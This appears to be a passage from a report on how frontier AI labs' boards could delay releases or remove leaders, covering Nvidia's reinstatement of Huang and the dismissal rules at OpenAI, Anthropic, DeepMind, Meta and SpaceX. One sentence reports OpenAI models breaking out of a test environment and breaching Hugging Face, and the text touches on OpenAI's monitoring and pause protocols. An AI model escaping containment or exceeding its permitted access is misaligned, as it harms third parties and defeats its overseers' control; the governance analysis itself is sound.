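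When Nvidia announced Huang's return, its shares had their biggest one-day percentage gain in 23 years, which added nearly $1 trillion to its value. This is stronger evidence that investors valued him, because the news was sudden. But the board's announcement also included reassurance from the US government, which may have calmed fears about the investigations. Based on prices in IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, the shares had lost about half of the gain by the morning of November 25, as other AI shares also fell.

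### Why Nvidia's board changed its mind

According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, President Trump told advisers on Friday, November 20, that he wanted Huang back. The board was already signaling privately that it was serious about reinstating him. Over the weekend, officials assured directors that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration had no objection to his return. The directors wanted the attorney general to confirm this himself.

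Huang met with the board for hours on Sunday, and the directors voted unanimously that day to reinstate him. They had left Kress, their interim chief executive, out of the talks. Semafor, a news site, reported that Trump had dialed into the board meeting, but Trump said only that he had been represented there.

Nvidia announced on November 23 that its board was satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead, and that government input had made the board confident he posed no security risk. The announcement didn't mention the code of conduct that Jones had cited six days earlier. *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (CBS News, 2026) reports that governance experts questioned the board's commitment to enforcing its own rules.

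Trump called his intervention "very important," and The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* also describes his role as decisive. John Coffee, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*, said the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House." But if the directors were leaning toward reinstating Huang before the weekend, pressure from investors and staff had probably already made them less determined to keep him out. The government's assurances then removed their main remaining reason to refuse.

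At OpenAI, the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft probably decided the outcome. Nvidia's directors instead faced pressure from the stock market and a president, and a frontier lab's directors could face both. Anthropic now has listed shares, so its directors would see investors react to a dismissal within minutes. A president who considered a lab's chief executive essential to the economy could also call its directors.

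The instability continued after Huang returned. On December 1, House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Nvidia's general counsel testified the next day and contradicted him, according to lawmakers cited in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he had not volunteered his affairs to the board, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that senators also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors.

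Some of the oversight that began during the crisis has continued since Huang's return. Nvidia has a new committee of independent directors for national security and export controls, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee. A lab's board that failed to remove its chief executive might still get better information, for example if the head of testing began reporting to the directors. But the chief executive may gain influence over the new oversight. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that he was making Nvidia's chief security officer report directly to him.

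### How fear of disruption protects a leader

*Nvidia stock slides as board weighs exit for CEO Jensen Huang* (Randall, 2026) reports that, before Nvidia's board had announced anything, several analysts warned that forcing Huang out could cut the share price by a further 20 percent. For a company worth about $4.3 trillion, that is more than $850 billion. Directors who believe a dismissal could cost thousands of times the $200 million in Taylor's model may tolerate a great deal from a chief executive before dismissing them.

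Huang owned only about 3.6 percent of Nvidia, so he couldn't outvote other stockholders, but the belief that nobody could replace him protected him. He has said publicly that he doesn't believe in succession planning, and the company had named no successor, although it had warned investors that poor planning could harm its long-term success. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, quotes an analyst who thought the board "knew it had no choice" but to bring him back.

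Leaders can create this kind of dependence deliberately. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that managers may choose investments that are worth more under their own leadership than under anyone else's. A lab's chief executive might personally handle the main relationships with investors, chip suppliers and government, or discourage deputies from building a following among the researchers. The board could still dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote, but the dismissal would do the lab more harm with each year that passed.

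A simple calculation shows how the risk of reversal adds to this protection. Suppose that a board wants to replace a careless leader, that a removal is worth 10 if it lasts, and that a reversed removal costs 15 because the lab suffers the disruption and the leader returns stronger. These numbers are illustrative. If *p* is the chance of reversal, the expected value of the removal is

10(1 − p) − 15p = 10 − 25p

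The removal is worthwhile only if the chance of reversal is below 40 percent. Its expected value is 5 if that chance is 20 percent and −5 if it is 60 percent. A board that expected a staff revolt as strong as OpenAI's might therefore sensibly leave a careless leader in place.

If the leader has no obvious successor, even a lasting removal might be worth only 5, because the lab would lack direction for months. The board should then remove the leader only if the chance of reversal is below 25 percent. Directors who consider their own positions may be even more cautious. A director who personally gains 1 from a successful removal but loses 5 from a failed one, perhaps by losing their seat, would vote for removal only if the chance of reversal were below about 17 percent.

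The chance that a removal will be reversed also depends on what employees expect, as it did at OpenAI, because those who think the old leader will return have little reason to commit to the new one.

### Ways to reduce the disruption

Boards can prepare for a removal, although most preparations would make it just as easy to get rid of a cautious chief executive.

A board can probably prepare best by finding a successor who knows the lab's research, has the staff's respect and has agreed to serve. If having one cut the chance of reversal from 60 to 30 percent, the expected value in the example would rise from −5 to 2.5. Ideally, the successor should take over permanently. At Nvidia, Kress was an interim chief and the board had hired a search firm, so the job was still open when Huang offered to take it back.

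A known successor has a reason to want the chief executive gone, which may make the two less willing to share information. The chief executive might promote a loyal deputy who would refuse the job in a crisis. An able deputy who has to wait too long could leave to run a rival lab.

A rule modeled on Germany's constructive vote of no confidence would require the board to name a permanent successor in the same vote that dismisses the chief executive. This would prevent a long search after a dismissal, but it wouldn't have applied to Huang's resignation. It would also slow urgent dismissals. If directors learned that the chief executive had hidden a dangerous test result, they might need weeks to agree on a replacement, and any candidate they approached could leak the plan. The rule could let the board suspend the chief executive in the meantime, but that would give the chief executive's supporters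 time to organize.

If a board publishes its reasons for dismissing a chief executive, staff and investors can weigh those reasons against their loyalty to that person. Nvidia's first announcement gave no reasons, and the organizers of the petition complained that the board had removed Huang without "meaningful due process." A board that dismissed a chief executive for overruling testers could publish the dates of the testers' warnings and how the company handled them. But a full account might reveal a security weakness, interfere with an investigation or lead to a defamation suit. Directors might also avoid acting on well-founded suspicions that they couldn't yet prove in public.

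Advance agreements with major partners could make a staff revolt less dangerous. A lab might ask its cloud provider to promise computing power for a year after any change of chief executive, and ask its lenders not to demand early repayment. The partners would probably want something in return, such as higher prices or a say in choosing the successor. A promise not to hire the lab's staff would be harder to get and could break competition law. None of these contracts would stop a president from putting pressure on the board.

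A lab can also make its employees' pay depend less on who leads it. It could commit to buying a set amount of stock from employees each year, so that a dismissal wouldn't threaten a share sale as it did at OpenAI. Or it could pay bonuses to employees who stay for a year after a change of leader. Bonuses of $1 million each for 3,000 employees would cost $3 billion and still might not outweigh loyalty to an admired founder. Secure pay could also make employees less likely to resist when a commercially minded board dismisses a chief executive for delaying a dangerous model.

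## Who can remove the leaders of today's labs

None of the labs discussed here has published a rule that gives its leader a fixed term. The labs differ in who can dismiss the leader, and in whether the leader has enough votes to replace or overrule those people. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have enough votes to do this, while Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic do not.

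### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of the company's equity. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The investors and employees who own most of the rest can't vote the board out.

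80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, describes how two state attorneys general blocked OpenAI's earlier plan to sideline its nonprofit's board completely.

If the company's directors refused to dismiss a careless chief executive, the Foundation could replace them with people who would. But the two boards have almost the same members, so directors who had backed the chief executive would have to use their Foundation votes to remove themselves from the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also worries about directors who serve on both boards, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

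Two members of the Foundation's board have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

OpenAI's directors must normally balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the public benefit. On safety and security questions, however, the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general require them to consider only the company's mission. A director would therefore have a strong legal basis for supporting three more months of testing. The same rule would support a director who wanted to dismiss a chief executive for refusing the testing.

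As a nonprofit, the Foundation has no stockholders. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the board add or remove members. If that rule still applies, the directors answer mainly to one another, and the attorneys general are the main outside check.

### Counting the votes at OpenAI

OpenAI is still private. Its filing for a share offering is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, expects the listing next year. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's rules for dismissing its chief executive comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial.

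Under the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account comes from an analysis by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Piedmont Exedra notes that Musk's lawyers had engaged him as an expert witness. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, summarizes his analysis.

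This is a second-hand account, and its numbers are not quite consistent. It lists eight directors in May 2026, seven of them with a vote. If Altman was the only employee among the seven, six directors could vote on his dismissal. It would need four of their votes, so three directors could block it. But Shopifreaks reports that Altman would need only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That would be true if the rule required two-thirds of all seven voting directors, because a dismissal would then need five votes, and three votes against, including Altman's own, would block it.

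If the rule does cover only non-employees, its effect depends on how many there are:

| Non-employee directors | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for two-thirds | Votes that block a dismissal under two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

With six non-employee directors, two-thirds and a simple majority are both four votes, so the new threshold makes no difference when everybody votes. With five or seven, two-thirds would require one more vote than a simple majority.

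The two-thirds rule may matter more when directors are absent. Under Delaware's default rule, four of seven directors make a quorum, and three of those four could dismiss a chief executive. Requiring the votes of two-thirds of all non-employee directors would prevent a dismissal by so few people.

Shopifreaks also reports that only about a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024. Those rules mostly cover stockholder votes, such as those to amend a charter, so the figure is weak evidence of how unusual it is to require a supermajority of directors to dismiss a chief executive.

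The new threshold, two-thirds of non-employee directors, would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. All three non-employee directors voted to dismiss him, and two would have been enough. They needed Ilya Sutskever's support at the time only because Altman and Greg Brockman also had votes. By excluding employees, the new rule would have made the dismissal slightly easier, but it would not have prevented the staff revolt and Microsoft's job offer that brought Altman back.

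The Foundation could also break a deadlock. Suppose that three of the company's six non-employee directors block a dismissal, and that the Foundation's board consists of the company's seven voting directors plus Kolter and Christiano and decides by simple majority. The three directors who want the dismissal, plus Kolter and Christiano, would have five of the nine votes at the Foundation, enough to replace the three who blocked it. The real membership and voting rules may differ, but the outcome could depend on the few people who sit only on the Foundation's board.

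Most commentators doubt that OpenAI's board will dismiss Sam Altman again. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged another dismissal extremely unlikely because Altman now had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, also saw little chance of one, but described a board that was putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic law blog, argues that OpenAI has moved steadily closer to an ordinary for-profit company, although the Foundation formally retains its powers.

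These are outsiders' opinions, and Axios and Olson imply different things about a three-month safety delay. If Altman controls the board, he can grant or refuse the delay as he likes. If the directors mainly want returns, he risks more by granting it than by refusing it, as in the worked example of a commercially minded board.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Much more is public about Anthropic, because it had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three, as Stokel-Walker explains.

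The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus, only the power to choose and remove directors. To remove him, the trustees would first have to persuade their four directors. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and wait for the new ones to vote. Under Delaware's default rule, four votes out of seven would be enough, even if the founders' three directors objected.

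The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that this share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and all the ordinary Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. The 50.1 percent doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues new stock, and it doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

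Amodei therefore needs the support of three other founders to control the share. One of them is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who also chairs the board. Benzinga reports that his own economic stake is only about 2 percent of the company.

Anthropic's seven founders together couldn't stop the Trust's four directors from removing Amodei. When a charter gives one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, Delaware law lets only that class remove them without cause. The founders therefore can't use their 50.1 percent of the vote to replace the Trust's directors, whereas Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace any director at Meta.

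The founders do influence the board in other ways. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the Trust elects most of its directors, and this exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on that committee. A director thinking of dismissing Dario Amodei would be discussing it on a board chaired by Daniela, his sister. The lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, might have to organize those discussions in her place.

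Anthropic's other stockholders have little formal say. Employees other than the founders can hold Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, and strategic partners can hold Class N stock, which generally doesn't vote. But staff and partners still have the kind of power that OpenAI's staff and Microsoft used in 2023, because researchers can resign together and a cloud provider can refuse to renew a contract.

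### Why Anthropic chose this arrangement

Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The prospectus warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the company's finances in the short, medium or long term. It also acknowledges that the founders' votes would make it harder for stockholders to remove directors and for an unwanted merger to go through.

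The founders' share stops investors from taking over the company through a stockholder vote, and the Trust can act if the founders lose interest in safety. If the Trust made poor decisions, the founders would still choose three directors who could argue with the other four.

Anthropic's board will become a classified one, with directors serving three-year terms, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists. This would slow down a hostile investor, but the directors could still dismiss the chief executive at any meeting. It would not slow down the Trust, as long as the Trust kept its power to remove its own directors between elections.

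Classified boards seemed to help young, research-intensive companies in Massachusetts, but Anthropic may no longer resemble those companies by the time most of its founders have left.

In 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said that investors and clients had asked him during OpenAI's crisis whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and that he had told them it couldn't (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). The article attributes Altman's dismissal to OpenAI's directors having no duty to increase stockholders' profits. Anthropic's directors have to consider stockholders' finances, so they would need to weigh the financial cost of a sudden dismissal.

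That duty makes a rash dismissal less likely but doesn't prevent one. If the Trust's four directors stopped trusting Amodei, they could vote him out as quickly as OpenAI's directors voted out Altman. Israel's answer must also have reassured investors partly because it suggested that Anthropic's leader was secure, even though the structure exists to hold the company's leaders to account.

### How stockholders could change the Trust

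The Trust's power over the board depends on rules that can be amended. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by people who helped design the Trust, describes three ways to amend them, one of which lets a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls such provisions a failsafe. It explains that the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power over the board, because the company will have more experience by then and less need to experiment.

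The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic went public, argues that if this failsafe lets stockholders rewrite the Trust whenever enough of them agree, the trustees may be unable to do anything that stockholders strongly dislike. It also complains that Anthropic had not published the details, such as the size of the supermajority, or shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

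Under the trust agreement, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust's terms. One explanation is that the Trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiary who could sue if the trustees ignored it, so somebody else must be able to take them to court. The clause does not necessarily let investors give the trustees orders. It is worrying only if stockholders could use it against trustees who were doing their job.

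The share structure in the prospectus resolves some of these doubts. The Trust now chooses four of the seven directors, a majority that was previously only promised. If the founders' share counts in the vote, outside investors also can't reach a supermajority on their own, because all the Class A stock carries only 49.9 percent of the vote.

But the founders could reach the failsafe's threshold with investors' help. If the failsafe survived the listing and needs 75 percent of all votes, the founders' 50.1 percent would leave them 24.9 points short, about half of the votes that Class A stock carries. The seven founders also own Class A shares, so they would need somewhat less than half of the other holders' votes. If the trustees tried to remove Amodei over a reckless launch that investors liked, four founders and enough of those investors might be able to abolish the Trust's power.

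The Trust's directors could dismiss Amodei in an afternoon, while a stockholder vote takes weeks to arrange. But the founders could later abolish the Trust and use their votes to elect a board that would reinstate him. This may be harder than it sounds, because Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult and requiring agreement from several parties. Whether the Trust can resist founders and investors acting together depends on which parties must agree.

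The prospectus also states that if someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission gets the Trust's special share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, The Standard reports. This protection is weak because few people can sue over a breach of that duty.

No document can show whether the trustees would use their power. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of five people for the job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or overruling the founders. This could mean that the trustees are timid, or that they have so far agreed with the founders.

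In late 2026 the Trust has formal authority over most of the board, and ordinary investors can't easily take that away, so "powerless" seems too strong a description. Its practical authority over Amodei is unknown, and would be weakest in a dispute where the founders, staff and investors all sided with him.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. He reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could normally replace him without a vote of Alphabet's board. The board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so they could replace the board if they agreed.

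Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also has shares that carry ten votes each, and he holds a majority of the votes by himself. Meta's directors could still dismiss him at a board meeting, but he could use his majority to replace them and get his job back, so a dismissal would probably last only if he accepted it.

SpaceX now owns xAI, Musk's AI lab (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg at least for a while, but SpaceX's charter gives its directors no power to dismiss Musk. Only the holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Insiders hold the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* calls this effectively a self-vote, because Musk controls most of the Class B stock.

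Reports differ on Musk's share of the votes. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) puts it at 85 percent, while Fortune (2026) reports 79 percent of the votes and 42 percent of the equity. The difference hardly matters for his tenure, which depends only on whether he holds most of the Class B stock.

Musk could keep his majority of the Class B shares even after selling most of them. According to Axios, Class B shares become ordinary Class A shares when their holders sell them, unless Musk is the buyer. Suppose Musk owns 90 of 100 Class B shares and sells 75 to other people. He would then own 15 of the remaining 25, or 60 percent. Unless another provision prevented it, he would still be the only person who could remove him, even though he had sold five-sixths of his holding.

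### The five chains of removal compared

| Lab | Who can dismiss the leader | Vote needed | Who can replace the people who decide | Duty of the people who decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's non-employee directors | Reportedly two-thirds | The Foundation's board, mostly the same people | Balance stockholders, people affected and the public benefit, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
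| Anthropic | The board | A majority, or four of seven | The Trust for four seats, stockholders for three, with the founders in control | Balance stockholders, people affected and the public benefit |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | None | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | Stockholders' financial interests |
| Meta | The board | A majority | Zuckerberg | Stockholders' financial interests |
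| SpaceX | Holders of Class B stock | A majority of the Class B votes | Nobody, since Musk holds that majority | Very little, since stockholders can mostly vote as they like |

Of the five labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic give power over the board to a body whose main purpose isn't profit, and only these two require the people deciding on a dismissal to give weight to the public. At Google or Meta, a director who wanted to dismiss a leader for skipping safety tests would have to argue that the risk was bad for stockholders. That is hard to argue when the risk is a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

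### Mission guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School object that investors supply the money at OpenAI and Anthropic, while people the investors didn't choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They worry that these people will overreach and harm both the investors and the mission, whereas critics usually worry that they will come to favour commercial goals. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) summarises Fried and Reiter's paper.

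Fried and Reiter call this Ben & Jerry's risk. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board, which largely chose its own members, would protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, any disputes stayed mostly private. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Several US states' pension funds sold their Unilever holdings, and Fried and Reiter think the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to the brand in the region to a business that kept selling there, so the board didn't achieve its aim either.

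Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. The directors put OpenAI's funding, partnerships and staff at risk, and most of those directors then lost their seats. Several prominent safety researchers later left the company. On this view, the board's attempt to protect the mission resulted in fewer people inside OpenAI to defend it.

How convincing this argument is depends partly on what counts as harm. Investors always lose something in a costly safety decision, so their losses alone don't show that the guardians overreached. A delay that cost stockholders $5 billion could be worth it if it prevented a serious attack on a country's hospitals. The claim that guardians can damage their own mission is harder to rebut, and OpenAI's experience gives it some support. But OpenAI's board had no committed successor and gave no public explanation, so its failure is weaker evidence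 against guardians who ask for a specific delay and publish their reasons.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also inexact in one respect. Its board controlled a brand, but Unilever owned the company and could bypass the board's decisions by selling the regional business to someone else. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust choose most or all of the directors of the company itself, so no owner above them could do this. Investors might still get around their decisions if staff and suppliers moved to a rival that would build the same model.

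Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's investors are better protected than OpenAI's because they have a "kill switch," a supermajority vote that can override the trustees. They accept that this also makes the Trust less able to protect safety. They were writing in May 2026, before the prospectus set out the final share structure. If the founders' share counts in that vote, investors can no longer override the trustees without the founders, which strengthens Fried and Reiter's objection and weakens the critique that the Trust is "powerless."

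The complaint that mission guardians answer to nobody is partly right. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own colleagues, and the people they are supposed to protect can't vote them out. But making them answer to investors would bring back the commercial pressure they exist to resist. A lab could instead require its guardians to publish how they voted and why, or let a court, regulator or other outside body remove those who neglect their duties. Attorneys general already have a version of that role at OpenAI.

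### Founder control

Some insiders at the labs can ignore investors, as guardians can. A group of public investment officials complained in a letter about SpaceX's plan to give insiders ten votes a share. According to Fortune, they argued that the plan violates the principle of one share, one vote, and that stockholders would carry most of the economic risk while Musk silenced them.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that the company's governance should worry even investors who think so highly of Musk that they regard his freedom from constraints as an advantage. One reason to agree is that the arrangement would not end if he performed badly. Investors who accept it because they trust his judgment today are also relying on his judgment in fifteen years, when he may be ill, distracted or wrong about a new technology.

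Like a fixed term, founder control protects cautious and reckless leaders equally. Meta's record on children's safety partly illustrates the risk. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against stockholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Those stockholders could speak and submit proposals, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat the proposals.

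Founders also have financial reasons to want growth that trustees don't have. The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, while Musk owns a large part of SpaceX. Anthropic's founders fall in between because they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price. The pledge may not remove the incentive entirely, since a founder who cares about a charity would still want to give it more.

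Because seven founders share control, four of the others could vote the Class F share against Amodei if he became reckless, and elect directors who would support his removal. Meta and SpaceX lack this check. It may be weak, because the seven have worked together for years and two of them are siblings. People who left OpenAI together over how to develop AI may also share the same blind spots.

### Who has close to an unlimited term

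Musk's position is more secure than a fixed term because it has no end date, there is no list of grounds on which a board could dismiss him, and no one else can vote him out. He could still lose it if he sold most of his Class B stock, became unable to work, or lost a legal case that forced him out. None of these depends on how he handles a request for three more months of testing, so he will decide that request based on his own view of the risk.

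Zuckerberg is almost as secure. Meta's board could interrupt his tenure by suddenly dismissing him, but the directors know he can replace them, so they have little reason to try.

Altman is in a weaker legal position than either. Under the reported rule, four members of the May 2026 board could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason, and he has no block of votes he could use to replace them. His protection comes from the memory of his 2023 dismissal and from directors who seem not to want to repeat it. He could lose that protection faster than a founder could lose their shares. If the staff lost confidence in him and a respected deputy was willing to take over, the same four votes might be enough to remove him permanently.

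Amodei can't outvote the people who can remove him. The Trust chooses a majority of his board, and its trustees gain nothing from a faster launch. He probably has less reason than Altman to fear dismissal for granting a delay, and at least some reason to fear it for refusing one. The worked example favored this combination for an indifferent leader, provided that the directors find out about refusals and that a dismissal would last. His decision in November to delay training is little evidence that the arrangement works, because he may well have done the same without the Trust.

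Hassabis has the least formal protection of the five. Pichai could replace him because of a three-month delay without asking Alphabet's directors. His standing among researchers probably gives him some of the security Altman had in 2023, because Google would risk losing part of the lab if it removed him.

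## Stopping a release or a training run without dismissing the chief executive

A board that wants three more months of testing can order the testing and keep its chief executive. It can also halt a training run, demand an outside review or cut the chief executive's pay. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, so directors usually don't need a special rule to do any of this. But they need to learn about a safety problem in time to act, which is one reason to give a small committee of directors the job of monitoring it.

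### Why a board might use a smaller power sooner

Suppose that a launch would do 10 units of harm if the testers are right to worry, that a three-month delay would do 2, and that dismissing the chief executive would do another 6 through disruption. Delaying the launch does less harm on average than going ahead if the testers have more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If the board also dismisses the chief executive, the harm from acting rises to 8, so that chance must be more than 80 percent.

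Dismissal might also prevent later careless launches. If preventing them is worth another 10 when the testers are right, the threshold for dismissal falls to 40 percent, still twice the threshold for a delay. The numbers are hypothetical, but a board can generally act on weaker evidence when the action does less harm.

A delay also avoids most of the problems that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. The board doesn't need to find a successor, and the staff keep the leader they know. If the testers turn out to be wrong, the lab launches three months late, but the directors have done nothing irreversible. Several vetoes in a row would be riskier, because the chief executive might threaten to resign over them.

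The power a board needs depends on the stage at which the danger arises. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A veto over releases would not have prevented the breach, because it happened during testing.

A board also can't meet quickly enough to stop a training run that has just gone wrong. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Directors could instead approve a rule for pausing in advance and check afterward whether staff followed it.

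An outside review costs less than a delay and could give directors information that management hasn't filtered. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, warned in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that voluntary auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company." She wants government to at least certify them.

Cutting pay is the weakest of these powers over a founder who is already very rich, and it has no effect on a model that customers are already using.

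### Why a veto may not change the leader's behavior

In the earlier worked example, a delay lowered the leader's payoff by 5. Suppose the leader again doesn't care about the safety gain, and a committee can veto the launch but can't punish anyone. If the leader tries to launch and the committee spots the problem, the leader loses the same 5 as by agreeing to the delay at the start. If the committee misses it, the leader loses nothing. So the leader always does better by trying to launch. The veto may stop a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the leader any more careful.

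A further penalty changes this. Let *v* be the chance that the committee spots the problem and *F* the penalty for having tried to launch anyway. The leader agrees to the delay at the start if

v(5 + F) > 5

| Chance that the committee spots the problem | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 1.25 |
| 50% | More than 5 |
| 25% | More than 15 |

In that example, the post was worth 100 to the leader, so a 5 percent chance of dismissal is a penalty of 5. A small risk of dismissal can therefore make a veto much more effective, even if the board rarely dismisses anyone. If the leader had a fixed term, the board would need another penalty.

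The table also shows why it matters who controls the information. A chief executive could present a new model as a minor update, or submit the test results a day before an advertised launch. If such tactics cut the committee's chance of spotting a problem from 80 to 25 percent, the penalty would have to be twelve times as large to have the same effect.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

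OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. The committee was originally an advisory body that was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024).

Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. The committee also gained authority to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Fortune (2024).

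The committee gets much of its information from the people it oversees. The Decoder reports that senior management briefs the committee on the evaluations of major releases. OpenAI also promised regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams, which could give the directors a second source. This contact would help most if the representatives could speak without their managers in the room.

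In October 2025, the committee became a central part of the agreements under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person committee with the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter, who leads the committee, can attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information it gets about safety decisions, but he has no vote there. The other three committee members sat on that board.

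Kolter described the power a little more modestly, telling O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." A company can refuse a request but must obey a veto. He may have been speaking loosely, since he also said that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing powers.

He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. Even a record with no vetoes would be ambiguous, since staff might fix problems early to avoid an objection.

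The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, so in principle the threat of dismissal backs the veto. But in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability finds it hard to see how the two boards could oversee themselves when they overlap so heavily.

The same scholar noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The change matters because the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A director could still argue that releasing a dangerous model would violate the current mission of benefiting all of humanity, but the old wording would have made that argument easier.

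### The reported reorganization of 2026

In May 2026, an unsigned article by AI Brief (2026) claimed that OpenAI had reorganized the committee again, so that safety evaluation was now done mainly within the technical organization and was no longer an independent function of the board. The article cited no document or witness.

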